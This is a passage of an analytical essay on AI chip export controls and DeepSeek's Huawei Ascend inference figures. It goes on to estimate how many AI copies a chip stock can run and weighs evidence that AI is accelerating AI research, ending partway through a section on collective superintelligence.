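Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China fell. Chinese firms could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently use them lawfully in someone else's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In May 2026 the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) made clear that selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary required a licence,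 but Chinese companies could still rent them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, covers the renting of computing power and is explicitly aimed at "training or running" advanced models. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

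Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which for each chip is roughly

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000, so the limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites the same number from TechCrunch. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, including cooling, and Bahi's figure of 150 Wh per task, 750 H100s could complete about 120,000 coding tasks a day. If inference became ten times as efficient, the same chips could complete about 1.2 million a day and still be within the limit.

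The rule may also restrict training more than inference. Its limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. A large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, so it would exceed the limit, but a company that only serves users could rent 700 chips at each of ten sites. Whether that is allowed depends on how officials interpret "linked". Morrison Foerster says the term covers facilities networked to balance workloads as a unified whole, so a service that sends each user to the least busy site might count.

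The bureau's legal authority is also in doubt. It now maintains that the 2023 rules already banned such rentals, but WilmerHale notes that it had asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. Hindustan Times cites a consultant who thinks middlemen may be able to lease capacity in places like Japan or Kazakhstan.

Based on the Institute for Progress's figures, China would lose about 44% of its AI compute if the rule and tighter policing ended all renting and smuggling. Inference would have to become about 1.8 times as efficient to make up for the loss. That would take a little over six months at the 3-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. China's output would then return to its earlier level, but China would still have lost ground to the United States, which would have had the same efficiency gain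 without losing any chips.

### DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It added the code to DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that anyone may use the code and that it also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek also released two hours of data from its service, comparing the 950DT with a competing chip. According to HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入*, DeepSeek did not name the competing chip, but people in the industry generally take it to be Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

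The table combines these data with figures from World Journal's *中國算力助攻 AI大模型獲利爆發* and TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*.

| Measure, per chip | Ascend 950DT | Blackwell | Ascend as a share of Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | about 1,000 trillion operations a second | about 6,000 trillion | 17% |
| Tokens read per second (prefill) | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Revenue per hour | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |
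| Tokens generated per second (decode) | about 6,800 | about 16,000 | 42% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 50% |

The Huawei chip does relatively better at generating text, which depends on bandwidth, than at reading prompts, which depends more on arithmetic. The 42% slightly overstates its performance because each user also got slower answers, at 138 tokens a second compared with 239 on the Nvidia chips. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT's generation rate at about 30% of a GB200's when both respond equally fast.

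Huawei's Ascend chips have quickly gained on Nvidia's Blackwell. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used to estimate that one Blackwell was worth four Ascends, and by revenue it is now worth 2.7. Much of the change came from software. TecnoAndroid reports that each Ascend 950DT used to generate 2,469 tokens a second. DeepSeek then rewrote the basic routines and spread the model's experts over 64 chips instead of 32, and the rate rose 2.75-fold. When each chip holds fewer experts, it has fewer weights to read for each batch. Huawei connects more chips at high speed than Nvidia does (128 in this system, compared with 72), which makes this splitting easier.

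According to Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), DeepSeek also designed V4, the predecessor of V4.1-Flash, partly for inference on Ascend chips. Gains from optimizing for Ascend mostly benefit China even when the code is public, because an American company without these chips has little use for routines that make them faster.

### What a buyer would pay

Which chip is the better buy depends on cost as well as revenue. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* points out that DeepSeek disclosed neither the price of the chips nor the cost of energy and maintenance. Epoch assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 earns about 1.35 times as much revenue per dollar spent on chips. Freedom Bunker relays another calculation that assumes prices of $37,500 and $50,000, at which the B300 earns twice as much per dollar. These ratios matter little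 to a Chinese company that cannot buy Blackwell chips such as the B300, as long as the Huawei chip makes money.

World Journal reports that Deutsche Bank estimates DeepSeek's gross margin on Huawei chips at about 80%. The bank considers this the high end of what other companies could expect, since DeepSeek probably pays Huawei less than they do.

The revenue figures also come from favourable conditions. DeepSeek measured them during an afternoon peak, when chips are busiest, although it valued the tokens at its lower off-peak prices. The system had already cached 97.2% of the input, so the chips rarely did the prefill work at which Ascends are weakest. V4.1-Flash is a fairly small model designed for cheap serving. The 950DT would probably perform less well with a large model and uncached prompts. Because DeepSeek published the code, other companies can test this on their own traffic.

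### Training and chip supply after the release

DeepSeek has shown that a Chinese company can serve a good model to large numbers of paying customers on Chinese chips. Training one is harder. Huawei's 950DT has only 17% of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia Blackwell, so a training run limited by arithmetic would need about six times as many chips, even if Huawei's software used them as well as Nvidia's uses Blackwells. More chips also have to exchange more data. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. Deutsche Bank thinks large-scale pre-training needs the best foreign chips. If Chinese laboratories cannot train competitive models, cheap inference will help them less.

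Chip supply is less of an obstacle to serving small models than the totals suggest. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026. At 6,800 tokens a second each, they could generate nearly 190 trillion tokens a day. Real systems would generate fewer, since they also have to read prompts and are sometimes idle. TecnoAndroid puts DeepSeek's entire traffic at 155 trillion tokens a day, most of which are presumably cached input.

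But Chinese companies are clearly short of the chips they want for running larger models and agents and for training new systems. Hindustan Times reports that Tencent expects slower training and delayed updates for its models, and that Alibaba's shortage of compute could worsen over the next two years. Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are worse off because they make no profit and depend on new models to raise money.

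UBS thinks domestic chips could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would make China much less dependent on Nvidia, but the domestic share would rise even if China's total supply fell, as long as the supply of foreign chips fell faster than that of Chinese ones.

### Whether efficiency weakens the controls

One view is that efficiency undermines export controls, because a country with better methods needs fewer chips. In a simple calculation by Somala, if controls left China with one-fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but its inference were 30 times as efficient, China could run twice as much inference. Somala considered such an advantage plausible because DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost about 27 times less to use.

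The calculation is correct, but it compares two companies' prices, which include their profits, and the 27-fold advantage did not last. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 at $2.19 per million output tokens, when OpenAI's o1 cost $60. Eleven days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and coding, for $4.40, reducing DeepSeek's price advantage to 2-fold.

Lennart Heim, who wrote the paper on the access and performance effects with Pilz and Brown, argues instead that efficiency makes controls matter more. A laboratory with more chips can adopt an efficient method too and get more out of every chip. Each chip that controls keep out of China would likewise have done more work. Somala supports the same policy for a different reason, arguing that China's efficiency multiplies the value of every H20 it can buy.

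The current shortage supports Heim's view. Chinese companies could sell or use more inference than their chips can provide, so having a tenth as many chips would still matter to them after a tenfold gain in efficiency. His view is weaker for work where performance beyond a certain level isn't useful, such as keeping a hospital's records. An efficient model on Huawei chips may be enough for that work.

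Controls can also push Chinese buyers toward domestic chipmakers, which the argument about the value of each chip leaves out. Freedom Bunker relays a Reuters report that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and services in 2027 and may now move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers. More customers would give Huawei more money and more experience with demanding software, which Epoch thinks could help it improve faster. For the next few years, this gain is probably small compared with the chips China loses, because SMIC and CXMT cannot expand fast enough to fill all the orders.

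### When a shared gain widens the gap

An efficiency gain available to both countries can favour the one with better chips. In the earlier example, a model with 50 billion active parameters served 100 users with 4,000 tokens of context each. Suppose it runs either on an Ascend chip, which each second reads 4 terabytes and does 1,000 trillion operations, or on a Blackwell chip, which reads 8 terabytes and does 6,000 trillion operations in the same time. The calculation ignores how much data fits on each chip.

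| Set-up | Ascend, time per token | Blackwell, time per token | Blackwell's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45 ms | 22.5 ms | 2-fold |
| Weights half the size, caches a tenth | 10 ms | 4.8 ms | 2.1-fold |
| The same, plus speculative decoding where it helps | 10 ms | 2.0 ms | 4.9-fold |

At first both chips spend most of their time reading from memory, so the Blackwell is twice as fast. Smaller weights and caches speed up both, but then arithmetic limits the Ascend, and speculative decoding would only slow it down because it uses more arithmetic. The Blackwell still has spare arithmetic capacity, so speculative decoding with two guesses per pass, each with an 80% chance of being right, more than doubles its speed again.

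Somala describes the same effect in an earlier DeepSeek method that cut caches by over 90%. The method made old chips more useful but widened the lead of new ones for short and medium contexts. With very long contexts, reading the cache remained the bottleneck, and the gap between old and new chips was smaller. So cheaper inference may favour China more on long agent tasks than in chat, at least until caches become so small that arithmetic limits those tasks too.

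### How large a private gain would have to be

The next table shows how large a gain China alone would need to close various gaps, and how long that gain would take if algorithmic progress is 3-fold per year.

| Gap | Gain needed | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| One Ascend 950DT compared with one Blackwell, by revenue | 2.7-fold | 11 months |
| Huawei's 2026 output compared with Nvidia's, by bandwidth | 19-fold | 2.7 years |
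| Huawei's 2026 output compared with Nvidia's, by arithmetic | 26-fold | 3 years |

Chinese laboratories would need three years of ordinary progress to close the last gap, even if American laboratories made none in that time. A single 26-fold breakthrough would close it immediately, but only for inference, and only until American laboratories found the method or Nvidia sold enough additional chips.

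Such methods do not seem to stay private for long. DeepSeek publishes its methods. American companies are more secretive, but Hindustan Times says Chinese models have been only about six months behind American ones. Distillation helped Chinese laboratories keep up, and American laboratories are now trying to prevent it, so the lag may grow. If a laboratory kept all its algorithmic progress secret for six months and its rivals made no progress, it would be about 1.7 times as efficient as they were. That lead is enough to matter in a close contest but is tiny compared with the gap in chip production.

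Laboratories could become more secretive. Somala warns that Chinese laboratories might withhold future breakthroughs if they or their government saw a strategic reason to. American laboratories could do the same. If the United States alone had a 5-fold gain, a 26-fold lead would become 130-fold.

### Spreading AI through the economy

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that these comparisons should focus on how widely each country uses AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies past industrial revolutions and concludes that countries gained more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the industry that produced it. In the 1980s, for example, Japan led in several electronics industries, but the United States was better at putting computers to use in the rest of its economy. On this view, trained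 engineers and firms willing to reorganise matter more than a lead of a few months in the best models.

China's government also emphasises use. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. Whether Huawei's chips would be enough for that depends on what people do with them. At 1 kilowatt per H100, Huawei's 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would provide about 21 gigawatt-hours of H100-level computing a day. (Huawei's own chips would use more electricity to do the same work.)

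- If each of China's 1.4 billion people asked a chatbot ten questions a day at 0.3 Wh each, they would use about 4 gigawatt-hours, about a fifth of that.
- If each person gave a coding agent one task a day at 150 Wh, they would use 210 gigawatt-hours, nearly ten times as much as one year's chips could provide.

So chip controls can hardly stop China from giving everyone a chatbot, but they can slow the spread of agents. A tenfold gain in efficiency would bring widespread use of agents within China's reach, even if the United States had the same gain. This favours Ding's view over a comparison of ratios, because once both countries have enough inference for most of their firms, their success depends more on what the firms do with it.

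But Ding's historical cases unfolded over decades, and a country that used AI agents to speed up AI research might gain an advantage much sooner. Somala gives this as a reason to count inference as part of the contest over new capabilities. More chips would let a laboratory run more automated researchers at once and test more ideas, and early discoveries could help it make later ones. A lead in chips would then matter before the rest of the economy had caught up. It would also matter in cyberwarfare, one of the Commerce Department's stated reasons for the November rule.

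### The choice of supplier in other countries

Countries without large AI industries have to choose both a model and the chips to run it on, which can come from different countries. A bank in Brazil can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on American chips. Lower inference costs make this easier, since the bank needs fewer chips and does not have to pay an American laboratory's prices.

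Developers who can choose freely among AI models already send a lot of work to cheap Chinese ones. HK01 reports that the OpenRouter marketplace handled 252 trillion tokens in the last week of November 2026, and that Chinese models in its ranking processed 166 trillion of them. HK01 puts this at 11.9 times the use of American models and says Chinese models had been ahead for 31 weeks in a row. That ratio seems to count only models that made the ranking. If all the remaining tokens had gone to American models, the ratio would be 1.9. OpenRouter is also only a small part of the market, and its customers can switch models easily. Large companies with direct contracts may choose differently.

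Some firms also build on Chinese models and code. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) quotes an analyst who says small AI teams can now adapt DeepSeek's code instead of starting from scratch. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which has also reported that a Saudi company launched a language model based on a Chinese one.

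China has much less to offer in chips. TechNode reports that Huawei Cloud has started to sell access to Ascend 950 chips abroad. But Huawei cannot yet fill its orders at home, so every chip it uses for foreign customers leaves one fewer for Tencent or ByteDance. More efficient inference would let Huawei serve more foreign customers with each chip, so it could compete in countries that mainly want to run existing models. The 950DT's weak arithmetic remains a serious drawback for a country that wants to train its own models.

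The November rule requires a licence to export advanced American chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The easiest way for Brazil to get the best chips may therefore be to let an American cloud company build the data centre. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies. The Commerce Department also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

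A government that worries about depending on Washington could rent Ascend chips from Huawei, but it would then depend on a Chinese company that has too few of them. It might do better to run open-weight models on whatever hardware it already owns. Each gain in efficiency makes that option more useful.

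## How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

If inference becomes cheaper, a country or company that can't buy more chips can still run more AI on the ones it has. The AI population of a stock of chips is the number of copies of a model it can run at once. *Counting AGIs* explains that this number matters because a hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. If such systems were so expensive that the world could run only a few, almost nothing would change at first.

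### Counting the copies

The calculation needs three numbers:

*AI population = chips × tokens per second per chip / tokens per second per copy*

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that in 2025 OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference and generated roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 460 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, a large data centre with chips equivalent to 700,000 H100s would generate 322 million tokens a second. If each copy of the model generates 50 tokens a second, the data centre could run 6.4 million copies. If inference were ten times cheaper, the same chips could run 64 million.

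The result depends heavily on what the copies are doing. OpenAI's traffic in 2025 was mostly chat, and agents have much longer contexts. In the earlier example of 100 users with 128,000 tokens of context each, a chip generated only 92 tokens a second, and at that rate the data centre could run 1.3 million copies. But agents often wait for their tools to finish, and the chips can serve other agents in the meantime.

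Measuring the number of agents directly avoids some of these assumptions. Nvidia describes a benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, that replays recorded coding sessions, including the pauses while agents use tools. The contexts in these sessions average about 27,000 tokens. The benchmark measures how many agents a system can run at once before their answers become too slow.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar calculation for the whole world. They used forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to estimate how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could produce, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. The chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by at least as much as a tenfold gain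 in efficiency would.

### Why copies are hard to convert into workers

An agent can work 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40, so each agent works as many hours as 4.2 employees. On this basis, Li and Bye's agents running the best models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, but hours are a poor measure of how much work gets done.

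Epoch AI's study of OpenAI tried two ways of converting tokens into days of human work. The first starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second starts from software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on such a task, so a day's work would take 800,000 to 8 million. The example data centre generates about 28 trillion tokens a day, which gives these figures:

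| Tokens counted as one day of human work | Workers matched by the data centre | The same, inference 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (speed of thought) | 115 million | 1.15 billion |
| 800,000 (software tasks, low end) | 35 million | 350 million |
| 8 million (software tasks, high end) | 3.5 million | 35 million |

The top and bottom rows differ 33-fold, so the choice of conversion affects the result more than the tenfold gain does. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI's chips in 2025 could run 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate of the human brain's compute gives only about 100,000.

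These figures apply only to tasks the model can already do, so they don't mean that AI could replace that many people. On a task the model can't do, a million copies may achieve no more than one. The rate also varies among the tasks it can do. Epoch AI notes, for example, that GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would take.

Counting cached tokens as new work can also inflate the estimated number of AI workers. Inc. Russia reports that over 85% of the tokens agents process on the OpenRouter marketplace are cached context, so counting every token as new work would overstate the number of workers at least sixfold.

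It is also unclear whether anyone would pay for so much work. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster, some agents will have to work for much less than today's prices or have no paid work.

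### How fast the population is growing

The world's installed AI chips had 4.6 times as much capacity for agent work in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and 2.6 times as much peak 8-bit compute, according to Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for the growth in agent capacity. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, with their larger memories and fast links, supplied about 73% of the capacity for agent work but only half of the peak compute.

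Better software adds to this. If algorithms also became 3 times as efficient in a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the number of copies at a fixed level of capability would grow by

*4.6 × 3 ≈ 14-fold per year*

At that rate the population would double about every three months.

This probably counts some gains twice. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate adjusts for hardware costs falling by only 30% per year. If newer chips improved inference by more than that, the 3-fold figure already includes some of the hardware gain. Low precision causes a similar problem, because a model stored at 4 bits runs much faster on chips built for 4-bit arithmetic, and Li's index already includes that speed-up. Counting only growth in peak compute as the hardware gain gives 2.6 × 3, or about 8-fold per year, so a range of 8- to 14-fold is more reasonable than a single figure.

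Growth from hardware will probably slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the installed stock will fall towards 3.3-fold per year. The population of AI workers will grow more slowly still if users move to newer models that need more computation per task, as they have tended to do.

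### MacAskill and Moorhouse on research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that growth like this could transform research. They estimate that the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year and that inference becomes about 10 times as efficient each year, so the amount of thinking AI can do grows about 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, because the world trains new researchers slowly, so in percentage terms the amount of AI thinking grows more than 500 times as fast.

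Growth in AI research effort hardly affects total research effort while AI does only a small share of the work. Once AI's contribution matches that of humans, the total starts to grow almost as fast as AI's contribution does. If humans and AI each contribute one unit, a year later AI contributes 25 and humans about 1.05, so total effort has risen from 2 units to 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect diminishing returns and other obstacles to reduce the effect, but still think a century of technological progress could take less than a decade.

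Later data support their figure for compute growth. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. Their 10-fold gain in efficiency looks high for technical progress alone. If efficiency rose 3-fold per year, AI effort would grow 7.5-fold per year, and total effort would rise from 2 units to about 8.5 in the first year. Research effort has never grown that fast, so the argument still holds with the lower figure, provided that AI can do the whole of a researcher's job and that extra effort produces extra discoveries.

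### Amodei's millions of instances

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could be reused to run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He based this on the size he expected computing clusters to reach by about 2027.

A rough check doesn't require knowing the model's size. Training takes three times as much computation per token as inference, so chips that trained a model on *D* tokens could generate 3*D* tokens in the same time, if they worked equally efficiently at both. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens in 100 days, that is 17 million tokens a second, enough for about 350,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second, or 2 million at the speed of human thought (about 8 tokens a second).

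So the chips used for a training run of that size would run fewer copies than Amodei claims, especially since chips usually do less arithmetic per second in inference than in training. The larger example data centre, at 322 million tokens a second, could run nearly 4 million copies at 10 times the speed of human thought, or about 400,000 at 100 times. Amodei's "millions" is therefore plausible at the lower end of his range of speeds. This assumes that the powerful model would need no more compute per token than GPT-5 did, which may be too optimistic.

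### When a gain applies to every installed chip

Researchers use the word "overhang" for a build-up of resources that a new discovery can put to use all at once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes one that existed before ChatGPT. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to making chips for AI. The world's AI computing capacity has since grown 1,000-fold.

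The next overhang could be the AI chips already in data centres. A tenfold efficiency gain that works on existing hardware would apply to all of them at once, while one that needs new chips would spread only as fast as manufacturers delivered them. The table compares these cases with a tenfold gain in software spread evenly over two years. It assumes the installed stock of chips grows 2.6-fold per year and sets today's population of AI workers to 1.

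| Time | No gain | Sudden gain, all chips | Sudden gain, new chips only | Gradual gain, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 year | 2.6 | 26 | 17 | 8 |
| 2 years | 6.8 | 68 | 59 | 68 |

After about two years, the three kinds of gain lead to nearly the same number of AI workers, because the stock of chips grows so quickly that even a gain limited to new chips catches up. The sudden gain matters most in the first months, when a company could have ten times as many AI workers as its managers, customers and regulators had planned for. If only that company had the technique, its lead over competitors with similar chips would also be largest then.

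Some software gains take longer. A faster way of running an existing model may take only days to install, but smaller caches like DeepSeek's require training a new model.

The effect of a gain also depends on whether chips are scarce when it arrives. Suppose a company uses only a fifth of its chips because most of the work it could give them isn't worth the cost. A tenfold gain might make that work worthwhile, and the company could go from running one copy to running fifty. If all its chips are already busy, the same gain takes it only from one copy to ten. In 2026 the second case is closer to reality. Second Thoughts reports that Anthropic has had frequent outages, and that botched attempts to free up capacity made its coding agent worse at least three times.

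During a shortage, a sudden gain is still very valuable because there is no other quick way to get more copies. But customers are already waiting for them, so each copy the company assigns to its own research costs it revenue.

### Evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research

A laboratory might accept that loss of revenue if the extra copies helped it build better models sooner. Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier laboratories together have around 10,000 employees. One per cent of the 7 million digital workers it attributes to OpenAI would be 70,000, about seven times as many. If copies could fully replace researchers, progress should already have become many times faster.

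The measured speed-up is much smaller. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

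Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae also reports two weaknesses that METR acknowledges. The measure uses tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees with many of the conclusions and says the redactions avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster.

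A twofold speed-up in overall progress would require a much larger one in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in three steps:

- Models improve through more training compute and better methods. If both used to contribute equally and only methods speed up, methods have to improve 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
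- Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise 4- to 9-fold.
- The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much as without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers those answers very weak evidence because people answered with little thought.

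Cotra stresses that a tenfold increase in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way. Cheaper inference is closer to hiring, since it mainly provides more copies. An operator can turn part of the gain into speed by running fewer copies on each chip, but the amount that many copies can achieve together depends on how well they cooperate.

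METR's finding also doesn't separate the effect of more copies from that of better models. Anthropic's researchers had both, and they told METR that AI helps mainly by assisting people and seldom contributes fully autonomously. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* similarly reports that OpenAI's "automated research intern" can do well-defined tasks lasting several days under human direction. To isolate the effect of cheaper inference, a laboratory could give otherwise similar research teams the same model but different token budgets. Stewart reports in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, so the company evidently expects some benefit from larger budgets.

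### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

An AI researcher with a promising idea usually has to test it by training a model, and cheaper inference doesn't make that training cheaper. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from 80% to less than 50%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute for experiments is separate.

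Anthropic's spending makes Tadepalli's argument plausible. Epoch AI finds that the company's total spending on compute has been growing 4-fold per year. If its compute for research grew as fast, the formula implies that this alone would multiply the speed of software progress by almost 1.9 each year. That figure overstates the effect of compute, because some growth is needed to offset the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and part of the spending goes to serving customers.

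In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI's growing contribution to its own development. But The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote that attributes the steep improvement of OpenAI's models in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capability, but he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

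Greenblatt's formula shows what a tenfold fall in the cost of inference might do:

| Effect of the tenfold gain | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|
| 10 times the labour, same R&D compute | 3.5-fold |
| The same, but people still have to do a fifth of the work | 2-fold |
| 10 times the labour, 1.7 times the R&D compute | 4.5-fold |

In the second row, the human part of the work takes as long as before, so total labour rises only 3.6-fold. The third row allows for the chips that cheaper inference would free. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025. If demand stayed the same, a tenfold efficiency gain would cut that to 4.4%, leaving 1.7 times as much compute for training and experiments. But customers are waiting for more tokens, so OpenAI would probably free much less. Cheaper inference would also reduce the cost of some experiments, especially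 in reinforcement learning.

The formula itself is the most doubtful part. It implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments, so 100 times the labour would make progress almost 13 times as fast on the same compute. Researchers can substitute labour for compute to some extent, for example by looking for bugs before a run or testing ideas on smaller models. But some ideas may work only at large scale, and then extra researchers would soon be left waiting for results.

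Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that it saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic in experiment compute, algorithms, training compute or data over the next 12 months. METR has little confidence in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic is also rapidly buying more compute, so the finding doesn't show what would happen if the number of copies rose tenfold while the compute for experiments stayed the same.

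This dispute matters for regulation. Tadepalli concludes that the importance of experiments favours rules that restrict R&D compute. Such rules could slow AI research even after a breakthrough in inference, provided that labour can't easily replace experiments. Otherwise, a laboratory could make up for much of the restriction by running more copies of its models.

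## When many AI systems together are more capable than one

Ten thousand copies of a model have the same knowledge as one copy and tend to make the same mistakes. Together they may achieve more than one copy would with more time, depending on how they split up the work, check it and combine the results.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "collective superintelligence" for a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in most fields. A "quality superintelligence" is a single mind that thinks much better than people do. Bostrom expected collectives to do best on problems that split into parts that can be solved in parallel and verified separately. Cheap inference helps such a collective directly, because the same money pays for more members.

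In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services". Each service does one bounded task, such as translating a text or testing a circuit, and together they can do whatever people want done, including developing new services. No single system needs to be generally intelligent or have long-term goals of its own. A job may call dozens of services, so the arrangement is practical only if each call is cheap.

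In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that delegate to one another. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, one agent plans a financial report, a second finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends, though none could write the report alone. They expect many specialists to exist because the best general models cost too much to use for most tasks.

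That last argument gets weaker as inference gets cheaper. If a task costs $1 with a general model and 10 cents with a specialist, the specialist saves the customer 90 cents. After a tenfold fall in both prices, it saves 9 cents, which may not be worth the trouble of finding and connecting to it. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists may still be slightly cheaper. Cheap inference makes large collectives affordable, but more of them may then consist of copies of one general model.

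### Many attempts at the same problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

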